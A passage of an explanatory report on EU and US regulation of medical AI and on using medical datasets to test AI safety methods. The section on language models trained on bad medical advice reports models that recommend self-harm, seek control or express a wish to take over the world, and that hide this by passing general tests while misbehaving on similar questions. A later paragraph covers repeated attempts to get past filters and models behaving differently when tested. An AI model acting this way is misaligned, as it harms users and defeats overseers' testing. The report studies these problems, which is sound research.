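The Act sets no minimum sensitivity or specificity, so the company and the notified body have to decide what accuracy is good enough. Technical standards should help, but they are late, and the EU gave this as one reason for postponing these duties.

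The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postpones the high-risk duties for medical devices to 2 August 2028. For the uses in Annex III of the AI Act, such as recruitment, the duties start on 2 December 2027. Lawmakers moved only machinery to the part of the Act where most duties don't apply directly. They rejected a proposal to move medical devices there, as Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains.

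Until August 2028, the company therefore has to comply with the MDR but not with the duties in the table. A few other parts of the AI Act already apply. For example, companies have to support their staff's understanding of AI, and a diagnostic chatbot has to make clear to users that they are talking to a machine.

The duties could still become narrower. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission has to specify where the MDR already protects patients equally well, so that companies don't have to meet the same requirement twice. The Omnibus also lets developers use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias when other data isn't sufficient, which should make subgroup tests easier.

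Products on sale before the deadline don't have to meet the new duties until their design changes significantly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that one unit sold before the deadline is enough to qualify, so a company that sells a single copy of its software in July 2028 can keep selling that version. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include software for public hospitals, must comply by August 2030 in any case. For other customers, the rule gives companies a reason to leave an old model unchanged when a better one is available.

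There may also be too few inspectors. Temporary rules allow notified bodies for medical devices to assess high-risk AI from 27 July 2026 until January 2028, about six months before the duties begin. Team-NB, the notified bodies' association, warns in *Artificial intelligence Council Parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules* that its members may need a completely new designation, and that lawmakers have largely wasted almost two years in which countries could have set up the procedure.

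### Legal duties to explain

Neither US device law nor the AI Act requires the nodule software to explain why it marked a spot. The AI Act does require that radiologists be able to interpret the output and use it properly. The software's instructions must describe explanation features only "where applicable", so a heatmap is optional and nobody has to prove that it is faithful.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of the AI's role in a decision and the main reasons for the decision. The right applies only to uses listed in Annex III, and only to decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Annex III includes emergency patient triage but not ordinary diagnostic software.

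Under EU data protection law, patients may also have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a decision with serious effects is fully automated. The EU's highest court ruled in 2023, in a case about credit scores, that producing a score can itself be such a decision if whoever receives it relies on it heavily. The rule probably doesn't apply when a radiologist properly checks each mark the software makes, but it may apply when a clinic follows the software automatically.

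In the US, providing an explanation helps software qualify for the decision-support exemption from FDA review. This treats understandable software as though it were also verifiable. Exempt software still needs an accuracy study.

### The UK

Great Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates diagnostic software under rules from 2002. These rules put much of the software in the lowest risk class, where companies can certify their own products. The MHRA also accepts devices with EU certificates, so the nodule company could use its EU certificate in Great Britain after registering. Northern Ireland follows the MDR.

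### Changing software after approval

Six months after launch, the company wants to retrain its software on images from two new makes of X-ray machine. In the US, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new application. Arnold & Porter's *Virtual & Digital Health Digest* (2026) reports that the FDA sent a company a warning letter over unauthorised software changes to a patient-monitoring device.

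The company can avoid repeated applications with a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews along with the device. The plan has three parts:

1. The planned changes, for example adding the two makes of machine.
2. The method for each change, including the training data, the test, the pass mark and how to inform hospitals.
3. The risks of the changes, and how the company will control them.

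The plan might require a test on 2,000 new X-rays, with sensitivity no more than 2 percentage points below the original version's. If the update passes, the company can release it without asking the regulator again. If it fails, the old version stays in use. The company can't use the plan to turn the software into something else, such as a tool that diagnoses cancer without a radiologist.

The pass mark for each update should be based on the original version's performance. If an update's sensitivity only has to be within 2 percentage points of the previous version's, five updates could lower it by 10 points. Repeated attempts also make it more likely that a bad update will pass. If each bad update has a 5% chance of passing by luck, a company that tries ten of them has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) that at least one will pass.

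The Progressive's *The AI Race is Putting Patients at Risk* (2026) notes that the FDA has finalised guidance on planned changes to AI devices. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* lists guidance on such plans for medical devices in general as one of the agency's priorities for 2026. A draft Senate bill, the PATIENT AI Act, would go further and let the FDA evaluate software changes on a rolling basis, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* (2026). The AI Act has a provision similar to the US plans. Changes that the company specified and the assessor reviewed at the start don't need a new assessment, but the company still has to follow the MDR's own rules on significant changes.

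### Detecting drift before the diagnoses arrive

Software can also become less accurate when nobody changes it, because patients, machines and hospital routines change. This drift is hard to detect in nodule software because a missed cancer may not be found for a year or more. Until then, the hospital can monitor what goes into the software, such as the make of X-ray machine and patients' ages, and what comes out, such as the share of X-rays with a mark and how often radiologists dismiss the marks.

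An alarm limit shows when a change is too large to be ordinary variation:

limits = p ± 3 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Suppose the software normally marks 8% of X-rays and the hospital takes 1,000 a week. The limits are then 5.4% and 10.6%, and staff investigate if the weekly figure falls outside them. Chance alone would cause a false alarm about once every seven years, or about every five months if the formula used 2 instead of 3. The wider limits are better for a company watching five measures at 20 hospitals, because the narrower ones would give it four or five false alarms a week.

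Something like this happened with Epic's sepsis model at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Researchers, including some who tested the model at Michigan, found that daily alerts at 24 US hospitals rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%, so alerts per patient more than doubled (1.43 / 0.65 = 2.2). Michigan's hospital turned the model off in April 2020. The rise in alerts was a good reason to investigate at once, but it couldn't show on its own that the model had become less accurate, because hospitals had postponed routine operations and the remaining patients were sicker.

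Conversely, the software can miss more nodules while its alarm measures stay normal. If a new X-ray machine causes the software to miss ten real nodules and mark ten false ones, the share of marked X-rays stays the same. The hospital therefore also needs to follow up patients, including a random sample of those whose X-rays were unmarked, because checking only marked X-rays won't reveal the nodules missed on the others.

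Detecting a drop in sensitivity takes time. Suppose a hospital confirms ten lung cancers a month among its X-rayed patients, and the software's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%. Out of 81 cancers, the software would normally miss about 8, and the upper alarm limit would be about 16. At 80% sensitivity it would miss about 16, so the hospital would need about 81 cancers to reach the limit. That would take about eight months, plus the wait for diagnoses. Twenty such hospitals would see 81 cancers in less than two weeks, but a failure at one of them could go unnoticed in the pooled figures.

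When outcomes do arrive, they can reveal drift that other measures miss, as they did with EuroSCORE, the heart surgery model described earlier.

### Incidents and withdrawal

Companies also have to report serious harm to regulators. The table gives the main deadlines, counted from when the company learns of the incident.

| | Usual deadline | Urgent cases |
|---|---|---|
| US | 30 days | 5 working days if urgent action is needed to prevent substantial harm |
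| EU and Great Britain | 15 days | 10 days for a death or unexpected serious deterioration, 2 days for a serious threat to public health |

Incident reports are a poor way to detect drift in nodule software. A product with 90% sensitivity misses one cancer in ten even when it works as promised, so a single miss doesn't show that the software is faulty. If the radiologist missed the cancer too, the hospital may record a human error and never tell the company. The MDR partly addresses this by requiring companies to report significant increases in less serious incidents, but this works only if someone counts those incidents.

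When monitoring finds a fault, the company can warn users, restrict the software to certain machines, restore an earlier version or withdraw the product. Regulators can order a withdrawal if the company doesn't act. Hospitals need their own plan. An expert interviewed by Penn LDI, a health policy institute, advises them to decide in advance how to monitor and retire AI tools and how to report and escalate problems. The plan should name someone who can turn the software off immediately, and radiologists need enough practice to work without it.

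### Models that hospitals build

The nodule software might face far fewer rules if a hospital had built it for its own patients. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) says that models hospitals develop internally often fall outside the FDA's jurisdiction. In the EU, a hospital can make and use its own device without involving a notified body if the device meets the basic safety requirements and no equivalent commercial product meets its patients' needs. Because no notified body is involved, the device also appears to fall outside the AI Act's high-risk rules for medical devices.

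According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, argued in 2026 that Congress should create a specific framework for AI models that academic medical centres develop and use. He wants these models neither regulated as commercial devices nor left unregulated. The three experts RAPS interviewed support the plan. Gottlieb had earlier objected to device rules for AI in health-record software. AEI's *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine* warns that adding one AI function could cause a whole record system to be regulated as a device.

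There are good reasons to treat hospitals differently. A hospital can test a model on the patients it will be used for, find out what happened to them, and adjust the model as the hospital's routines change. A national approval process also makes less sense for a model that only one hospital uses.

But a hospital that builds a model also judges its own work, and a missed cancer is as dangerous for its patients as for patients elsewhere. Academic centres have statisticians who can test a model properly, but Cohen points out that some hospitals can't afford to evaluate and monitor AI. Affiliated hospitals with different patients may also start using the model.

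A separate framework seems reasonable if its requirements depend on the harm a wrong output could cause. For a model that influences cancer diagnoses, hospitals should at least register the model, have outsiders review the test, publish the results and report serious errors. A hospital that gives the model to another hospital should have to show that the model works there too.

### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring after it

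Some reformers want regulators to let AI onto the market sooner and monitor it more closely afterwards, an option that the FDA's discussion paper on generative AI also raises. Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* argues that review before sale is insufficient for AI devices because many behave in unpredictable ways that emerge only in use. It proposes low-cost monitoring of the riskier ones, including periodic retesting on existing data. Retesting could reveal that a supplier has changed its language model. But the nodule software would give the same answers to the same old X-rays, so retesting couldn't reveal a change in the patients or machines.

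Dreyer and Hillis (2026) criticise the FDA in *The FDA’s AI Double-Talk* for defending its current system against a petition that called that system unsuited to newer AI. The American Hospital Association has asked for risk-based standards for monitoring AI devices after deployment, according to Becker’s Hospital Review's *AHA urges HHS to align AI rules with existing healthcare regulations*.

The FDA is already trying such an exchange in a pilot called TEMPO. According to Empirical Health, a health company, manufacturers can enter the market early if they collect data on safety and effectiveness, which they can later use to apply for full authorisation. The FDA expects to choose up to ten manufacturers in each of four clinical areas.

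Both delay and early release can harm patients. Suppose 500 hospitals each see ten lung cancers a month. If the nodule software helps radiologists find two more cancers in every 100, delaying its release by a year means 1,200 later diagnoses. If its sensitivity is really 80% instead of the promised 90%, it will leave 500 more cancers unmarked each month than doctors expect. Radiologists would notice some of these, but the earlier studies suggest that many would be less careful when the AI marks nothing.

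A gradual release would reduce this risk. The first ten hospitals would together see 100 cancers a month. About a month of cases would be enough to detect the lower sensitivity once the diagnoses arrived, and the software would fail to mark only ten more of those cancers than expected. If the results were good, the company could then expand to other hospitals.

The exchange makes most sense when harm shows up quickly and someone reliably records it, and little sense for software whose mistakes take years to appear. Regulators should set the monitoring plan, the alarm limits and the conditions for withdrawal before the first sale, because once hundreds of hospitals depend on a product, the hospitals and the company both have reasons to explain away bad results.

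## Medical data as a test of general AI safety methods

AI safety researchers also use medical data to test methods they hope will work for AI in general. Experts have already labelled many scans and slides, so researchers can tell when a model is wrong. Hospitals differ in their machines and laboratory methods, so data from a new hospital is a realistic test of how a model handles unfamiliar cases. Researchers know some shortcuts to look for, such as a model relying on chest drains. The harm an error could do is also easy to see. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (2025) used slides of possible cancer partly because a missed tumour is the most dangerous error in that setting.

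A method that works on medical data may still fail elsewhere, so it matters whether anyone has repeated the test on other data.

### Robustness and Camelyon17

Camelyon17 is a collection of microscope slides of lymph nodes from people with breast cancer. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of ten datasets in which the test data differ from the training data, includes a version of it. Its version has about 450,000 small patches cut from 50 slides, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. The model predicts whether the centre of each patch contains tumour. Half of the patches do, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Researchers train the model on data from three hospitals, use a fourth to choose settings, and test on the fifth.

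The WILDS team compared ordinary training with three methods meant to make models robust:

- CORAL penalises a network if the averages and correlations of its internal features differ between hospitals.
- IRM penalises features for which the best final classifier differs between hospitals.
- Group DRO concentrates on the training hospital where the model does worst.

None of them beat ordinary training at the fifth hospital. Three papers from 2026 report newer scores. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* reran ordinary training. Siddique, Siddique and colleagues, in *Evidence Field for Histopathology*, tested a very small classifier they designed. Zheng, Chan and colleagues, in *Scalable Bayesian Gaussian Process Classification for Cancer Histopathology*, used features from Phikon, a foundation model trained on about 40 million tissue images.

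| Method | Accuracy, fourth hospital | Accuracy, fifth hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, 2020 | 84.9% | 70.3% |
| CORAL, 2020 | 86.2% | 59.5% |
| IRM, 2020 | 86.2% | 64.2% |
| Group DRO, 2020 | 85.5% | 68.4% |
| Ordinary training, 2026 rerun | 78.7% | 67.3% |
| Evidence Field, 2026 | 84.5% | 86.8% |
| Phikon with a small neural network, 2026 | – | 81.1% |
| Phikon with a Gaussian process, 2026 | – | 97.3% |

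In 2020, the ordinary network scored 93.2% on new patches from the training hospitals. The fall to 70.3% somewhat overstates the effect of changing hospital, because the 93.2% was measured on patches from the same slides as the training patches. In a fairer comparison, adding one labelled slide from the fifth hospital to the training data raised accuracy on that hospital's other nine slides from 71.0% to 82.9%, a larger gain than any of the three methods gave.

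Accuracy also varied widely between training runs that differed only in their random starting point. The standard deviation at the fifth hospital was 6.4 percentage points, so a team that trained the network once could easily have reported anything from 60% to 80%. Accuracy at the fourth hospital didn't reliably predict which runs would do well at the fifth.

The 2026 scores aren't directly comparable with the older ones. Phikon was trained on a huge number of outside images, and Zheng and colleagues say their result isn't meant as a standard leaderboard entry. Siddique and colleagues trained from scratch, but part of their advantage may come from a weak baseline. The ordinary network they used for comparison scored only 59% at the fourth hospital, far below the 2020 network.

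The gain from the Gaussian process, which averages over many possible classifiers that fit the training data, is also easy to misread. Zheng and colleagues tried an approximation that needs less compute on the same features. It ranked patches just as well (an AUC of 0.994, against 0.992 for the full version) but classified only 84.8% of them correctly. At the standard 50% threshold, it missed 30% of the tumour patches, compared with 3% for the full version. A hospital using the approximation might therefore close much of the gap by using its own slides to set the threshold.

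The three robustness methods also generally failed to help on the other WILDS datasets, which include wildlife photographs, satellite images and computer code. The clear exception was a set of online comments, where Group DRO raised accuracy for the worst-served group from 56% to 70%. Success on Camelyon17 has carried over to other datasets less than failure has. When researchers later added unlabelled data to WILDS, the only clear successes were on Camelyon17 and the satellite images.

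### Uncertainty and diabetic eye images

*A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks* (2019) used eye screening as a test of uncertainty estimates. As in the referral tests described earlier, the model passes the photographs with the least certain predictions to an expert.

Bayesian deep learning estimates uncertainty by using many plausible versions of a network instead of one. Suppose every version gives a 50% chance of disease for one photograph, while for another, half the versions give 95% and half give 5%. The average is 50% both times, but for different reasons. The first photograph may be too blurred for anyone to judge. The second may come from an unfamiliar camera, in which case more training data could make the versions agree.

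Researchers can separate the two with entropy, which measures how undecided a probability is, from 0 bits for certainty to 1 bit for 50%:

disagreement = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions

This is 1 − 1 = 0 bits for the first photograph and 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits for the second. *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (2022) extended the earlier work into the RETINA Benchmark, a suite that accounts for both kinds of uncertainty.

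The 2019 paper also criticised the field for relying on a popular collection of small datasets, because this drew attention to methods that don't suit large problems. The same objection applies to eye images, since the best method for deciding which retinas to refer may not be the best for deciding when a language model should decline to answer.

More recent results give mixed evidence that uncertainty estimates stay reliable when the data change. In the conformal prediction study of eye images described earlier, the lists of possible grades were less reliable on outside collections. The full Gaussian process did better on tissue images. At the fifth Camelyon17 hospital, its stated probabilities were off by 2 percentage points on average, compared with 17 for the version that needs less computation and 19 for the small neural network. On PCam, a similar tissue dataset without a new hospital,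 the two Gaussian processes differed by only 4 points, so a test on familiar data could miss most of the difference between them. But both datasets contain lymph node patches, and Zheng and colleagues didn't test their method outside pathology.

### Finding and removing false cues

Testing whether an explanation exposes a shortcut is hard when nobody knows which shortcuts the model uses, so researchers can plant one. For example, they might add a small tag to most of the X-rays that show a disease, train a model on them, and confirm that its answers change when they remove the tag. They then check whether someone who hasn't been told about the tag can discover it from the explanations.

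In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran experiments of this kind with heatmaps, concept tests and rankings of the most influential training examples. These explanations were ineffective for detecting a false cue the user didn't already know about, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Heatmaps could also suggest that a model used a false cue when it didn't, which could lead a developer to "correct" a sound model.

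*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may work after all. It tests whether explanations from a model that uses the cue differ from those of a model that doesn't. This is a useful test of whether explanations contain information about the cue, but they can pass it without helping a radiologist. A computer might find a consistent difference across thousands of heatmaps that a radiologist would never notice in one. Hospitals also rarely have a model that doesn't use the cue to compare with.

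Once developers know about a cue, they can try retraining the model to ignore it. Reveal to Revise is a version of the retraining procedure described earlier, and its developers tried it on skin images, where plasters and rulers can act as shortcuts. The procedure is sensible, but it can't correct for a cue that nobody has noticed.

Pathology is a harder test because the false cue is the hospital the image came from. *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026) tested 20 foundation models for sensitivity to factors such as staining and scanners, and found weaknesses in all of them. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites an earlier study that could predict the hospital with 93–99% accuracy from the features of nine out of ten models.

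Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, measured how a link between hospital and diagnosis in the training data affects diagnostic accuracy. They varied the link from absent to complete across training sets and always tested on slides without it. Accuracy fell as the link grew stronger, though two of the six foundation models lost little accuracy on one breast cancer collection.

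They then applied ComBat, a standard correction that removes differences between hospitals in average and spread. It lowered the overall score in 34 of 48 combinations of model and dataset. On Camelyon16, an earlier collection in the same series as Camelyon17, it helped in 9 of 12 cases, but on another breast cancer collection it helped in only 1 of 12. A team that had tested ComBat only on Camelyon16 would probably have recommended it.

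Retraining the foundation model looks more promising. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) improved all ten models they tried. The average robustness index, which measures whether similar images share a tissue type or only a hospital, rose from 0.72 to 0.87. The researchers work for Waiv, which released two of the retrained models, so an independent test would be valuable.

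A model can also score badly on the index and still be accurate. The original Phikon scored 0.011 on the Camelyon part, almost the worst possible result, yet Zheng and colleagues reached 97.3% accuracy with its features. This is probably because the WILDS version of Camelyon17 has equal numbers of tumour and normal patches from each hospital, so a model gains nothing by recognising the hospital. High accuracy on this dataset therefore doesn't show that a model would avoid the shortcut in ordinary hospital data.

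### Language models trained on bad medical advice

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a narrow set of examples. In 2025, researchers found that fine-tuning can change a language model's behaviour far outside the subject of those examples, an effect called emergent misalignment. Medical advice is useful for studying this effect because doctors can identify wrong answers, and researchers can train another copy of the model on correct answers for comparison.

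*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, reports that models trained on bad advice in any of several fields became broadly misaligned, while copies trained on good advice did not, which rules out fine-tuning in itself as the cause. In 2025, Turner and colleagues trained similar models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of dangerous sports. According to *Activation Oracles* (2025), models trained on these datasets can recommend self-harm or express a desire to take over the world when asked unrelated questions.

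The effect therefore also occurs outside medicine, but in different forms. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that models trained on insecure computer code tend to seek control and violate privacy, whereas those trained on incorrect advice give directly harmful recommendations. It proposes measuring eight kinds of behaviour separately, before and after fine-tuning. A single misalignment score from a medical experiment could hide these differences.

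Researchers disagree about how common the effect is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. But in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), all four models became misaligned after training on each of three harmful datasets, including one of bad medical advice. Changes to the original training data had made some of these models behave much better beforehand, but didn't protect them. The studies used different models and measures, so they don't establish how often a developer should expect the problem.

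Several remedies seem to work at first. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that models usually learn the intended task before they become misaligned, so stopping training early avoids misalignment in most cases and keeps over 90% of the task performance. In the OpenAI study, training on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed misalignment in a model previously trained on insecure code. In *Activation Oracles*, two small models trained on equal amounts of harmful medical data and ordinary conversation showed negligible misalignment.

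However, *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes work in which diluting the data or later training on harmless data only hid the problem. The models passed general tests but still misbehaved when a question resembled their original training data. The encouraging results may therefore partly reflect which questions the researchers tested. Someone who has repaired a model trained on bad medical advice should test it on medical questions that resemble the training data, as well as on unrelated ones.

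It would be better to catch harmful data before training. *Knowingly Wrong* describes a method that finds directions in a model's internal activity corresponding to traits such as malice, then flags datasets that would push the model along them. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) instead tries to identify which training examples cause the misalignment. This could help a hospital fine-tuning a model on thousands of old consultations, some of which contain mistakes. But most of the experiments used deliberately bad advice. In the OpenAI study, ordinary human-written data caused broad misalignment only if the model was already slightly misaligned or became slightly incoherent, so a few mistakes in medical records may be much less dangerous.

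### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a method, developed at the University of York, for making such arguments about machine learning in fields such as healthcare, cars and manufacturing. AMLAS provides reusable argument patterns and a process for producing the evidence. Its six stages cover, in order, the machine learning component's role in the larger system, its safety requirements, data, training, testing and deployment.

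The IDx-DR trial can illustrate one line of argument. This is a reconstruction, not the maker's own safety case.

| Part of the argument | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The software is acceptably unlikely to leave an adult with diabetes without a referral they need |
| Requirement | Its sensitivity for more than mild retinopathy is above 75% |
| Evidence | It flagged 173 of 198 patients with the disease, or 87% (95% interval 82–91%) |
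| First assumption | Clinics retest or refer everyone whose photographs the software rejects |
| Second assumption | Patients whose disease it misses return for screening before they lose sight |

The evidence supports the requirement for patients with usable results, but the step from the requirement to the claim is weaker. A sensitivity of 75% allows the software to miss a quarter of the patients with the disease, which is acceptable only if those patients come back in time. The missed patients had milder retinopathy, which helps, but the trial didn't track whether they returned. A reviewer could reasonably ask for the clinics' attendance records before accepting the claim.

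Finding gaps like this is the main benefit of a safety case. The risk is that a company collects only evidence that supports its product, so the reviewer should also look for evidence against it. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applied AMLAS to a system that brakes for pedestrians, reports that the method produces 34 pieces of evidence. Even with that much evidence, one false assumption can undermine the safety claim.

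The braking example shows that the structure of the argument works outside medicine, but each new system needs its own evidence. The argument is much harder to make for a chatbot because nobody can list everything people might ask it, whereas eye-screening software has one task and a known group of patients.

### From medicine to other fields

A failure on medical data is often more informative than a success. If a method is claimed to make any model robust but fails on Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue slides, the claim is wrong. A method that succeeds there may have worked only because of something particular to tissue slides.

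The datasets are also smaller than they look. The fifth Camelyon17 hospital supplied 85,054 patches, but Siddique and colleagues count only nine patients there. Patches from one patient resemble each other, so the design effect described earlier applies. With about 9,450 patches per patient and an ICC of 0.1, the 85,054 patches would give about as much information as 90 independent ones. For a model with 85% accuracy, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points. The fourth hospital has eight patients, and when Siddique and colleagues allowed for the grouping of patches by patient, the 95% interval for their ordinary network's AUC ran from 0.39 to 0.87. Many differences between published methods could be due to which patients happened to be in the test.

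The WILDS team chose datasets on which ordinary models did much worse on the test data, and left out others where the drop was small. They also chose the fifth hospital because its patches looked the most distinctive. These choices suit a hard test, but they mean the benchmark can't be used to estimate how often a change of setting causes trouble in practice.

Most of the medical tasks are narrow as well. For example, a pathologist can check whether a patch contains tumour. For many of the failures that worry safety researchers, such as a model writing a long, subtly harmful plan for a company, there is no agreed answer to check against. Uncertainty estimates are especially hard to transfer to tasks without agreed answers, because testers need to know how often the model was right before they can judge its confidence.

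Most clinical data contain no adversary. A new scanner changes images in ways unrelated to the model's weaknesses, whereas an attacker looks for those weaknesses and keeps trying. If a filter catches 99% of harmful requests, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A model that behaves differently when tested would be a similar problem, which tissue slides and eye photographs cannot reproduce.

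Researchers can add some of this pressure themselves. In a planted-cue experiment, one team could choose the cue it expects to be hardest to find, and a second team could search without knowing what the cue is or whether there is one. Both missed cues and false alarms would count against the method. Medical images would still be useful for this, because a doctor could confirm that the planted cue has nothing to do with the disease.
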